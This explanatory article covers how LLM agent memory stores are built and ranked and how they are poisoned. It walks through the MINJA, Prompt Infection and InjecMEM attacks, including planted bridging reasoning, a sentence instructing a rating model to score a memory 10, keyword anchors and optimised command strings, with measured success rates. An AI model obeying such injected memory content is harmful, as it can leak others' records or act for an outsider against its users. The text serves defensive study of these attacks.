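# Memory schemas for LLM agents and their effect on retrieval and susceptibility to injected instructions

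## What does an agent's memory store contain, and how can an injected instruction get in?

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model reads text and writes a continuation of it. The program gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model writes (such as a web search, a database query or an email) and feeds the results back as text until the task ends. People use agents to shop, write code, manage calendars and look up hospital records.

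At each step, the model can work only from what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. The window holds the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents or web pages the agent has opened. These contents are lost when the session ends, so an assistant told about a penicillin allergy on Monday has no trace of it on Tuesday. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger window does not solve this by itself, because nothing automatically carries its contents into the next session. Developers therefore give the agent a store outside the model that it can add to and read back later.

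Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the resulting cycle with two short formulas. Let M be the store and U the user's input, meaning a question together with any attached document. A writer W picks out what to keep, so that after the session the store becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

the old records plus the new ones. In a later session with input U′, a retriever R selects records and the model G produces its answer or action y from them:

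y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The writer may be the model itself, calling a memory tool as ChatGPT does, or a separate program such as Mem0, which extracts records from the conversation afterwards. Either way, the answer in the second formula depends partly on old text, which someone other than the user may have supplied weeks earlier.

### Embeddings and top-k retrieval

A store soon outgrows the context window, so the program has to choose which records to return. Most systems choose by embedding. An encoder, which is a smaller neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. One common encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for every text. The program encodes the query in the same way and compares the two lists by cosine similarity,

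s = (e_q · e_i) / (|e_q| |e_i|),

where e_q is the query's list and e_i that of record i. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers in place of 384, a query at (1, 0) scores 0.99 against a record at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.22 against one at (0.2, 0.9).

Top-k retrieval returns the k records with the highest scores. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, mostly use k = 10. A record only has to score higher than the others to enter the context, because there is no minimum score. The score also measures only what a text is about. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), who work for the memory vendor xmemory, stress in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that a high similarity score is no evidence that a record contains the fact in question, let alone that the fact is true.

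Some systems don't use embeddings. They have a second language model select the records, or they place every stored memory in the context, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does.

### One record, field by field

A memory schema is the set of fields in every record and the rules for who fills them and how the program uses them. Petrov and colleagues compare it to a contract. If a required field is empty, the program can raise an error, whereas a detail can drop out of a prose summary without notice. In their toy example, a user explains that the team tried the database Postgres, found it slow and moved its session store to Redis. A schema with fields for component, database and status stores this as an active record for Redis and a rejected one for Postgres, so the program can answer a later question about the session store with a lookup.

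The table below shows a record from a hypothetical office assistant that reads a company's mail. The reader model is the language model that receives the retrieved records and answers or acts on them.

| Field | Value | Who fills it | Affects ranking? | Reader model sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "From May, Halden Supplies invoices fall due after 14 days, not 30." | The sender; the program copies it | Yes, through the embedding | Yes |
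| Topic | supplier payments | Language model | Yes, the encoder reads it along with the content | Yes |
| Importance | 7 out of 10 | Language model | Yes, it adds to the similarity score | No |
| Key fact | Pay Halden Supplies within 14 days | Language model | Yes, through the embedding | Yes |
| Source | email, outside sender | Program | No | No |
| Date | 21 April 2026 | Program | Yes, newer records score higher | Yes |

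Existing designs differ in almost every detail of how they fill and use a record's fields. In A-MEM, the language model writes keywords, tags and a description of the context, and the encoder processes these together with the content, so a tag can change a record's rank even though nobody searches by tag. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a confidence value, an identifier and a pending or deleted status; retrieval skips pending records until a person approves them. The source field is most often missing or weak. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems have no robust way of tracking where a stored entry came from.

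If a fraudster wrote the email about Halden Supplies, the fraudster chose the content outright. A language model generates the topic, importance score and key fact from that content, so an outsider has some influence over four of the six fields. The fraudster can't control the source or the date, but in this design the reader model never receives the source. It does receive the key fact, which reads like company policy. Lin and colleagues list retrieval keys, semantic labels and storage priorities among the things that could amplify an attack, because they determine which future queries retrieve a record.

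### Families of memory system

A scored observation log is a running list of what the agent has perceived, with entries ranked by a weighted sum of recency, importance and relevance to the current query.

Some systems, such as A-MEM, store memories as linked notes. When a new note arrives, the program finds the older notes most similar to it, and a language model decides which of them to link to it. The model may also rewrite the older notes' keywords, tags and descriptions, so a single malicious note could in principle change the labels on legitimate ones.

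Systems that extract facts, such as Mem0 and xmemory, store short statements instead of the conversation. Knowledge graphs store entities and the relations between them, so retrieval can follow those relations as well as search by similarity. But Petrov and colleagues note that the graph's nodes often still hold ordinary text.

The simplest memory stores are plain files and memory blocks, which hold text that the agent edits and later rereads. Agents differ in how they load this text into the context. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while the assistant OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

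Memory records differ in content as well as in how the system arranges them. Dash and colleagues distinguish factual memory (preferences, policies), experience memory (past tasks and their outcomes) and procedural memory (sets of steps for the agent to load and follow). They consider procedural memory the most consequential target because it directly governs what the agent does.

### Injected instructions and memory poisoning

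An injected instruction is text that an outside party places in content the agent reads, meant to direct the agent. For example, a web page might contain a sentence addressed to any assistant that opens it. Such sentences can work because, as Dash and colleagues explain, a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing in the sequence's structure separates commands from the material to work on.

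Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, similarly defines it as lasting corruption of memory that influences future decisions. The poisoned record need not contain a command. In one example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page leads the assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and the assistant then favours that brand whenever the user shops. The store itself offers no protection against this, and the threat model of *memorywire* acknowledges that the software cannot tell a real fact from a planted one.

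Memory poisoning is often just prompt injection with a delayed effect when it enters the store, but the stored record persists. A single-session attack needs its text in the context every time it is to have an effect, while memory poisoning, according to Dash and colleagues, needs only one successful write. Even if the web page that carried the instruction disappears, the agent still retrieves the record whenever a query resembles it. Lin and colleagues point out that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins, so a defence that checks one session at a time never covers both.

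Attacks differ in how much access they require. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, edits the store or knowledge base directly, which few outsiders could do. Lin and colleagues report that its success rate is above 80% with less than 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. The attacks that require the least access only need the attacker to publish a document or send an email that the agent later reads. They rely on one of the agent's own routes into memory, which may be an explicit request to remember, a standing policy, a summary or a newly written skill. An attacker who can talk to the agent but can't access the store has an intermediate level of access.

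### MINJA: poisoning by ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows that an attacker can inject content into an agent's memory just by talking to the agent. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each finished task as a record of the user's query and the reasoning the model produced for it. When a new query arrives, the program retrieves the three to five most similar records and shows them to the model as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate.

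In the hospital version, the attacker picks two patients and wants every later question about one, the victim, to return the other's data. The attacker cannot write a record that does this, so the agent has to produce it. The attacker asks a normal question about the victim and adds a plausible reason to consult the other patient's file. The agent's reasoning then opens with a general statement connecting the two patients, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and goes on to look up the wrong patient. The program saves the question and the reasoning together as a record.

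The appended text in that record's query makes it less similar to an ordinary user's question, so the agent is less likely to retrieve it. The attacker therefore repeats the question several times, removing part of the appended text each time. The agent retrieves the records from earlier rounds as examples, and these supply the step that the shortened query no longer includes. By the last round, the saved query looks ordinary, and only the reasoning stored with it is wrong.

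Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents, with nine victim-target pairs per setting. Injection success is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the intended reasoning. Attack success is the share of separate test queries mentioning the victim for which the agent's response contained that reasoning.

| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
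| EHRAgent, hospital records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, intensive-care records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping (Webshop) | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shopping (Webshop) | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| QA Agent, exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| QA Agent, exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rates were 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. On the medical and shopping data, performance on queries unrelated to the victim fell by less than two percentage points, so other users would have noticed little. On the exam questions, it fell by ten points. In an additional test with DeepSeek-R1, injection succeeded 100% of the time and the attack more than 90%. Llama-2-7B did worse than random guessing on the two sets of exam questions for which Dong and colleagues report its accuracy, and they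 concluded that attacking such a weak model proves little.

All of this assumes that every user of the agent shares one memory bank. Dong and colleagues argue that such sharing is common, and that an attacker facing separate banks could hijack an account. The rates above do not include the chance that this extra step fails. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their threat model.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, called MINJA's conditions idealised and ran a small version of the attack on a medical agent. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When they placed six legitimate records in the store, two of them about the victim patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

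This striking drop probably exposes a real weakness of the attack. The benign queries in MINJA's tests (50, or 30 for the exam agent) were unrelated to the victim, so hardly any benign records competed with the poisoned ones for the top retrieval ranks. Dong and colleagues saw part of this effect on MIMIC-III, where attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as they raised the number of benign queries from 25 to 100. On eICU and Webshop, attack success stayed above 80%.

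The evidence for this criticism is also limited. Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients and two attack queries, compared with MINJA's fifteen for each medical or shopping pair. They also retrieved records by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes between two strings and ignores meaning. When they allowed four attack queries and retrieved ten records instead of three, success rose again, to 38% and 27%. With six legitimate records and four malicious ones, retrieving ten can return the whole store, so the legitimate examples seem to have diluted the attack even then. They reasonably expect that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but they did not test this. MINJA shows that a person without access to the store can get records written into it, but its 76.8% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a busy system.

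### Storage, retrieval and action

An attack on memory requires three steps, each measured by its own rate. First, the agent must store the hostile content, and the injection success rate is the share of attempts in which it does. A later query must then retrieve the record, which the retrieval success rate measures. Finally, the reader model must act on the record. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, though studies differ in which cases they count in the denominator.

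Pulipaka and colleagues measured storage, retrieval and influence on behaviour separately. They counted an attack as stored only if a language model judged that the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning. When models managed their own memory, false preferences and beliefs entered the store in 99.8% of trials with GPT-5.5 and 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Retrieval depended mostly on the subject of the later query. An LLM-based memory manager returned these poisoned records for 90 to 95% of queries on a related subject and 3 to 8% of unrelated ones. Once a record was in the context of a related conversation, it shaped the assistant's behaviour in 42% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 85% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

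An agent can retrieve poisoned content without acting on it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the memory system Letta, running on a GLM model, retrieved poisoned content every time, but later behaviour met the attacker's objective in only 15.09% of cases. Some designs nearly eliminate the retrieval step. HERMES, for example, loads its saved memory at the start of each session, so a stored record is in the context even if no one asks about its subject.

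The names of these rates can mislead anyone comparing studies. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses "attack success rate" for three different quantities, and Dash and colleagues use it for storage alone.

| What the rate counts | Pulipaka and colleagues | *MIND* | Dash and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content enters the store | Injection Rate | ISR | ASR | ISR |
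| A poisoned record comes back | Retrieval Rate | ASR-r | – | – |
| The agent acts on it, given retrieval | Adversarial Usage Rate | ASR-a | – | – |
| The agent acts on it, given storage | – | – | RSR | – |
| The whole attack works | End-to-end rate | ASR-t | – | ASR |

Even rates in the same row can measure different things. *MIND* counts every wrong final answer in its ASR-t, including those the attacker never asked for, while Dong and colleagues count only responses that contain the attacker's reasoning.

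Multiplying the separate rates for storage, retrieval and use does not reliably give the end-to-end rate. For hostile instructions about an agent's actions, Pulipaka and colleagues report rates of 97% for storage, 98% for retrieval on related queries and 83% for use after retrieval when GPT-5.4 manages its own memory. The product is 79%, but when they linked the three steps in a single calculation, the highest end-to-end rate for any model on goals of this kind was 66%.

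## How does an importance score change what is retrieved, and can an attacker raise it?

Similarity alone is a poor guide to which memories matter. If a user asks an assistant to book dinner, last week's chat about a restaurant's wallpaper may rank above a note from March about a nut allergy. Some developers therefore store an importance score with each record, which raises or lowers the record's rank regardless of the query. In many systems, a language model reads each record and sets its score.

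### The Generative Agents formula

The best-known version comes from a social simulation. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims and ran its 25 inhabitants on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each inhabitant has a scored observation log in plain sentences, called a memory stream. Before an inhabitant acts, the program gives every record a score,

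score = w_rec · recency + w_imp · importance + w_rel · relevance,

and copies the highest-scoring records into the prompt, as many as fit. All three weights are 1.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. This is 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after thirty days.

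The language model assigns the importance score. When the program creates a record, it sends the model a scale from 1 (mundane, such as brushing teeth) to 10 (extremely poignant, such as a break-up), followed by the text of the new memory. The model scored cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The program requests the score once per record and stores it.

Park and colleagues say only that the importance score separates mundane memories from core ones. They don't argue for making it independent of the query, but this can help when similarity is a poor guide to which records matter. One of their example questions asks Isabella, who works in a café, what she is passionate about these days. Few of her records resemble that question, but a rating made in advance can still favour the party she is planning over the empty refrigerator. However, a high rating also raises a record's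 ranking for unrelated queries.

The program also adds up the ratings of the latest events, and when the total exceeds 150, it starts what Park and colleagues call a reflection. Sixteen events rated 10 are enough. The model writes questions about the 100 most recent records, the program retrieves memories relevant to those questions, and the program adds the model's conclusions to the stream as new records. An injected record that ranks high could therefore shape a conclusion that the agent later retrieves separately, though Park and colleagues were not studying attacks.

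Researchers disagree about how common the formula is today. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, write that most retrieval-based memories still use it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned memory, says that conventional systems treat all memories as equally important. This matters for security because an agent that ranks by similarity alone, like the ones MINJA attacked, has no importance score for an attacker to raise.

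### A ranking example

Suppose a memory store holds three legitimate records, A, B and C, and an injected record X. Relevance and recency already lie between 0 and 1. An importance rating s from 1 to 10 becomes (s − 1)/9, which puts it in the same range. The three scores have equal weight.

| Record | Relevance | Recency | Rating | Scaled importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
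| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.72 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| X, rating 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| X, rating 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

X ranks last by a wide margin with a rating of 2 and first with a 10, although its subject and age are unchanged. A 6 would be enough to put it first, bringing its total to 1.76, just above A's. An attacker's text could therefore rank first here even if the model finds it only moderately important.

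Park and colleagues' program scales each term slightly differently, setting the lowest value among the memories to 0 and the highest to 1. In a large store with ratings from 1 to 10, this gives the same importance values as the table. In a small store, one very high rating also lowers the scaled importance of the other memories. C has the highest rating of the four at first, so its scaled importance would be 1, but it would drop to 0.43 when X received a 10.

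The weights also matter, and developers choose very different ones. *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that try to anticipate a user's needs, gives importance a weight of 0.4 and recency and relevance 0.3 each. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. A copy of the source code of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, sets importance at only 0.15, with a comment that this makes it count less. The table below applies these weights to the same four records, using the same scaling as the example and assuming a weight of 1 for LangChain's other two terms.

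| Weights (recency, importance, relevance) | Order if X has a 2 | Order if X has a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (1, 1, 1) | A, B, C, X | X, A, B, C |
| *AURA* (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | A, C, B, X | X, A, C, B |
| *Measure Before You Manage* (0.5, 2, 3) | A, B, C, X | X, A, B, C |
| LangChain (1, 0.15, 1) | B, A, X, C | B, A, X, C |

With the first three sets of weights, the false rating moves X from last place to first. With LangChain's weights, X ranks third with or without the false rating, ahead of the record that the model rated most important.

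### Text addressed to the rating model

The model that rates a memory's importance has to read it, and may obey an instruction in it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this as part of a study of injected instructions that copy themselves between agents. An agent that reads such text repeats it in its own messages, which the next agent reads. If agents meet only occasionally, the text also has to be retrieved from memory between conversations, which depends partly on its importance score.

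Lee and Tiwari had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 rate the infectious text with and without a sentence telling any model that rated the memory to give it the top score. Over 100 runs, the sentence raised the mean rating from 1.94 to 10.00 on GPT-4o, which must have given the maximum of 10 every time, and from 1.00 to 9.84 on GPT-3.5. The ratings without the sentence were probably so low because a block of instructions isn't poignant in the way a break-up is.

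Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents on GPT-4o. The agents talked in random pairs, with four exchanges per turn, and the program retrieved the three memories that scored highest on recency, importance and relevance. Lee and Tiwari infected one agent at the start by overwriting its system prompt. Without the extra sentence, the infection died out after three turns, which they attributed to competition from memories with higher ratings. With the sentence, the infection reached all the agents, after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and, by their percentages, about 10.7 turns in the town of 50. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so the infection needs at least four turns to reach everyone in a town of 10, only slightly fewer than the 4.7 it took.

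This is good evidence that the rating decided the outcome in that town, since the two conditions differed only in the extra sentence. It is less clear how far the result carries over to other systems. Only three memories were retrieved, and a record with a low rating has a much better chance in a system that returns ten, or that fills the context window as Park and colleagues' program does. Lee and Tiwari also tested the rating with only one text.

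The models are also old, and searches found no replication on models from 2025 or 2026, so nobody seems to know how often a current model would follow such a sentence. Developers have trained newer models to resist injected instructions, and some may ignore it. Pulipaka and colleagues easily got false preferences into GPT-5.5's memory, which is a reason for caution, but a model that stores a planted claim won't necessarily give it a high rating.

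In newer designs, text written by an attacker can still reach the model that rates importance. The rating prompt in *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents* (2026) contains a description of the user followed directly by the interaction to be rated. *SF-AMS* (2026), a system for selective forgetting, also gives its rating model the user's message and the assistant's reply.

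An attacker may be able to raise the score without instructing the rating model. In *SF-AMS*, 30% of the score depends on whether the information will stay true for a long time and 25% on whether it concerns the user's core identity. A false claim about a lasting preference would seem to score well on both, even if it contains no instruction. Dash and colleagues describe another method, repetition. When an agent summarizes a long context, the model tends to treat repeated content as important, so an attacker can get a claim written to memory by placing it in several inputs.

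### How retrieval renews a record

A false rating has a lasting effect because Park and colleagues measure recency from the last time the program retrieved a record. In the example, X has a recency of 0.7 when its rating of 10 first causes the program to retrieve it. Its recency then returns to 1, which raises its total for the same query to 2.50. On a later, unrelated query, X's relevance might be 0, but it would still score 2.00, more than any legitimate record scored on the original query. If the program retrieves X at least once a day, its recency never falls below 0.88.

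Legitimate records benefit from the same rule. If the program returns three records, A and B come back with X and their recency also returns to 1, while C's keeps falling. Lee and Tiwari describe this feedback and consider it part of the reason the infection lasted. They didn't run the town with recency measured from a record's creation, so the size of the feedback's contribution is unknown.

Later systems have made past use count for even more. In *MemoryBank*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrow the forgetting curve from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus,

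R = e^(−t/S),

where R is the share of a memory that remains, t the time since the last recall and S the memory's strength. S starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each recall. Five units of time after its last use, a record that the program has never recalled keeps 0.7% of its original value, and one that it has recalled four times keeps 37%. The curve decides what the system forgets, while retrieval itself depends on similarity. A poisoned record that matches common questions would therefore become steadily harder to forget.

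Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, replace the rating with a measure they call heat. Their program groups exchanges on one topic into a segment and calculates

heat = number of retrievals + number of exchanges + recency,

with recency between 0 and 1. When the store is full, the program deletes the coolest segments. A segment with a heat above 5 moves on to long-term personal memory, where a language model uses it to update the user's profile. Three exchanges on a topic and two recent retrievals are enough.

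An instruction to give a rating of 10 would not affect heat, because no model assigns a rating. But a user who keeps asking about the subject of a poisoned segment unintentionally raises its heat. Promotion also matters more here than a high rank does in Generative Agents, because the program includes all of the user's recorded traits in the prompt for every answer. If the model derives a false trait from the segment, that trait will appear in later prompts even when the query doesn't resemble the original text.

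### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to let a program calculate the score. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) do this in *MEMOIR* for reasons unrelated to security. They object that a rating assigned when a memory is written stays the same even when later sessions show that the memory is useless. Their program makes no model call when it stores a record. After each answer, it calculates what share of a retrieved record's words also appear in the answer and raises the record's importance accordingly, by at most 0.30 at a time and to a maximum of 1. If the model's probabilities suggest low confidence in the answer, the program leaves importance unchanged. It also gives a bonus to records it has seldom retrieved, which counteracts the feedback described above.

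On 1,905 questions about long conversations, the full retrieval method found 11.92 percentage points more of the relevant evidence in the top five results than similarity alone. Updates to importance accounted for only 1.50 of those points. The updates might also help an attack that has already worked once, because an answer that repeats a short poisoned record gives that record a lot of credit. Importance never falls in this system. When Anand and colleagues let it decay, performance on questions that need several pieces of evidence fell by about five percentage points.

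Scores based on success have a similar weakness. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) gives the example of a false claim from an untrustworthy mirror of an official site. The lookup works, so the program records it as a success, and the claim starts with a high score. The system can correct this only later, for instance when the agent finds the official document and the program marks the old claim as obsolete. Dash and colleagues note that an attacker can also fabricate a record of a successful past task. Each time the agent follows the false procedure in that record, the system counts this as further confirmation.

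Using a program to score records also means giving up a language model's fairly good judgment of records that nobody has used yet. A nut allergy, for example, matters from the first day, even if nobody mentions food for a month. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 22 memories with those of 73 people who had read the same background, and the model's ratings stayed within one standard deviation of the human ones. We can't tell from this how the model rates text written to mislead it. A keyword rule, which *AURA* uses when no model is available, can also score new records, but an attacker who learns the keywords can include them.

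Another option is to keep the model's rating but limit its weight. In the worked example, any importance weight below about 0.39 keeps X out of first place even if X is rated 10. No weight keeps X below C, because X is more recent and, with a 10, also has the higher rating. A low weight also reduces the effect of accurate ratings, so below about 0.23, X ranks above C even with its accurate rating of 2.

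Even when one term is capped, retrieving a memory can still make it more likely to be retrieved again. *MemX* (2026), a local memory system, caps the bonus for frequent retrieval at 0.05, and its logarithmic formula gives a memory retrieved 100 times only about half of that. But recency, which has a weight of 0.25, also depends on when the memory was last retrieved.

*MEMOIR* limits the effect of importance differently, by multiplication. Importance increases a record's similarity score by some percentage, so a record with a similarity of zero gains nothing. If a scaled importance of 1 doubled the similarity score and the other terms were absent, X with an importance of 10 would score 1.00 in the example, still below A's 1.20. Multiplication would stop an injected record from being retrieved on unrelated queries. But it would also do little to help retrieve the allergy note when the user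 asks for a dinner reservation, which is the kind of case importance scores are supposed to help with.

Few experiments isolate the importance term, so it is unclear how much a developer would lose by reducing its weight. Park and colleagues removed whole parts of their architecture, such as reflection and planning, but did not report a version with only the importance term removed. *Measure Before You Manage* compared a version of their formula with simpler rules on eight coding tasks. The formula required 285 extra model calls for the ratings, and runs took 67 seconds longer on average than with a rule that discards the oldest material first. The number of repeated tool calls, the main outcome, did not differ significantly. The test was small and changed other things besides the ranking rule, so it can't show that importance is useless. Still, a small weight seems the safer default for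 an agent that reads text from strangers, because there is so little evidence of a benefit. Developers could also add a term for how much they trust a record's source.

Finally, a developer can show the rating model only a few extracted fields, such as the record's type and subject, instead of the raw text. An instruction in an email would then be less likely to reach it. But another model still has to read the email to fill in those fields, and the attacker can try to influence that model instead. Fixed scores for each type, such as a 9 for every allergy, would avoid some of this risk but would rate a mild allergy the same as a severe one.

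*Learn to Memorize* (2025) replaces the written rating with a small trained function that calculates importance from the embeddings of the memory and the agent's current situation. The function doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't simply instruct it to give a memory a 10. An attacker could still look for wording that scores well, and a detailed fabrication might do so, because the training examples appear to reward sentences with more information. Importance also depends on the current situation, so the program can't calculate it just once, when it stores the record.

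## How do topic tags and keywords change what is retrieved, and can an attacker exploit them?

An importance score raises a record's chance of retrieval on every query, while a topic tag raises it only on queries about that topic. If the office assistant's record of the Halden Supplies email has the tag "supplier payments", it is more likely to be retrieved when someone asks about invoices, but not when they ask about holidays. An attacker who gets a suitable tag onto a poisoned record can therefore target particular questions.

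### Filters, embeddings and links

The most direct use of a topic label is as a filter. The program identifies the query's topic, drops every record with a different label and ranks the rest. Suppose a store holds 1,000 legitimate records, twelve of them about supplier payments, and the program returns ten. An injected record with that label needs to outrank only three of the twelve. Without the filter, it would have to outrank all but nine of the thousand. Most of the other 988 would score low on a question about supplier payments anyway, so the filter helps an attacker most when the injected text matches the query poorly. The filter also limits the damage, because the program can't retrieve the record for queries on other topics.

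MemoryOS, the system by Kang and colleagues that ranks topics by heat, has a softer filter. It stores each user message and its reply as a page in one or more of its topic segments. For a new query, it first picks the best-matching segments and then the best pages within them. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, give the formula that assigns a page p to a segment g:

sim(p, g) = λ · cos(e_p, e_g) + (1 − λ) · J(p, g).

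The first term is the cosine similarity between the page and the segment's summary. J is the number of keywords the page and segment share, divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. A language model supplies the keywords. The page joins every segment whose score reaches a threshold.

For example, a segment might have the keywords supplier, invoice, payment and deadline, with λ and the threshold both set to 0.5. A page with a cosine similarity of 0.4 and the keywords supplier, invoice and payment scores 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.575, so it joins the segment. If the model had chosen the keywords "email" and "May" for the same page, the page would score 0.2 and would not join.

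A program can also pass the labels to the encoder together with the content. Suppose a record's content has a similarity of 0.50 to some query and its tags, encoded alone, 0.90. If the embedding of the combined text lay midway between the two, its similarity would be about 0.73. Real encoders don't average embeddings this neatly, but labels that use the words of likely questions should still raise a record's similarity to those questions. The attacker doesn't write the labels, but a model derives them from the attacker's text, so an email that names its subject plainly will probably match related queries better through both its own words and its tags.

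The program can also use labels to help decide which records to link. When it later retrieves one record, it can return the linked records as well.

### How A-MEM processes a note

A-MEM puts labels into the embedding and also uses them for links. Xu and colleagues modelled it on the Zettelkasten, a way of keeping notes on cards that each hold one idea and refer to other cards. Each note is a set of seven fields,

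m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L},

with the original content c, the time t, keywords K, tags G, a context description X, an embedding e and links L.

For each new memory, a language model reads the content and time and writes keywords (K), tags (G) and context (X). *ElasticMem* (2026), which compared A-MEM with a different memory design, prompted the model for at least three keywords (nouns, verbs and key concepts) and at least three tags for broad categories such as domain or format. The encoder then turns the content, keywords, tags and context into a single embedding.

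The system then links memories by using similarity to find candidates and having the language model choose among them. Xu and colleagues want the model to find connections that similarity misses, such as the one between a cause and its effect.

The last step, called memory evolution, rewrites older notes. For each nearby note, the model receives the new note, the old one and the other neighbours, and any revised version replaces the old note. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code handles linking and rewriting in one model call, so the same interpretation of a new note determines both.

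Papers describe retrieval differently. In Xu and colleagues' formulas, the program encodes the query and returns the k most similar notes without using the links. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes embedding search combined with link traversal, and the version in *ElasticMem* first adds keywords to the query. How exposed an agent is to attacks through links therefore depends on which version its developer runs.

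The reader model may also see some labels but not others. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* tests how models read A-MEM notes using its own prompt, which shows each note's text, keywords and context but not its tags. In such a setup, tags the reader model never sees could still affect which notes are retrieved.

### What links and rewriting contribute

Xu and colleagues tested parts of the design on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations spanning up to 35 sessions. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The table gives the unweighted mean F1 over five question types, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

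| Version of A-MEM | Mean F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| No links, no rewriting | 14.1 |
| Links, no rewriting | 29.2 |
| Links and rewriting | 35.9 |

Links account for about 15 points and rewriting for about 7. All three versions wrote tags and encoded them, so the experiment can't show what the tags contribute. On this test, a developer who switched off rewriting for safety would lose roughly a fifth of the score.

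The results for each type of question are harder to trust. Xu and colleagues emphasise the gains on multi-hop questions, which require evidence from several sessions. But when Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) reran A-MEM on Llama 3.2 3B in *ER-MIA*, their scores resembled those in the first version of the A-MEM paper only if some category names were swapped. Multi-hop questions scored 26.4 in the original and 19.5 in the rerun, where questions about time scored 25.4. Some of the gain credited to multi-hop reasoning may therefore belong to questions about time, though swapping the names would not change the averages in the table.

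### InjecMEM: tying a record to a topic

MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, needed a series of queries and worked on questions that named a particular victim. Tian and colleagues tried to poison a whole subject, such as health or finance, with a single message. Their attacker can't read or edit the memory store and doesn't know how retrieval works. The message combines an anchor that ties the record to the topic with a command that makes the reader model produce a chosen output.

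For a narrow topic, the anchor contains a short passage on the subject and an instruction to the keyword-extraction model to return a particular keyword. Lee and Tiwari addressed a similar sentence to the model that rates importance. For a broad topic, such as health, the anchor also includes a few general terms and a long list of subtopics, which should place the record near the middle of the topic in the embedding space. Users phrase health questions in many ways, and a record near the middle is fairly close to most of them.

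The command is a string of apparent nonsense found by an automated search, which repeatedly replaces parts of the string and keeps the version that makes the target output most probable. An attacker can't know where in the context the record will appear or what will surround it, so Tian and colleagues averaged this probability over several simulated prompts with the string at different positions. The search requires access to the weights of the agent's model.

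They tested the attack mainly on MemoryOS with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filled the memory with synthetic conversations from 19 domains, injected one poisoned exchange about the target domain, and then asked about 50 questions on that domain. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The attack counted as successful if the response contained the target output, a fixed insulting refusal. The table shows how often the program retrieved the poisoned page on the first question after the injection and over the first 10 and 50 questions.

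| Anchor and command | First question | First 10 | First 50 | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic paragraph, optimised command | 58.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% | Not reported |
| Broad anchor, plain command | 59.4% | 38.7% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Broad anchor, optimised command (InjecMEM) | 61.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% | 76.6% |

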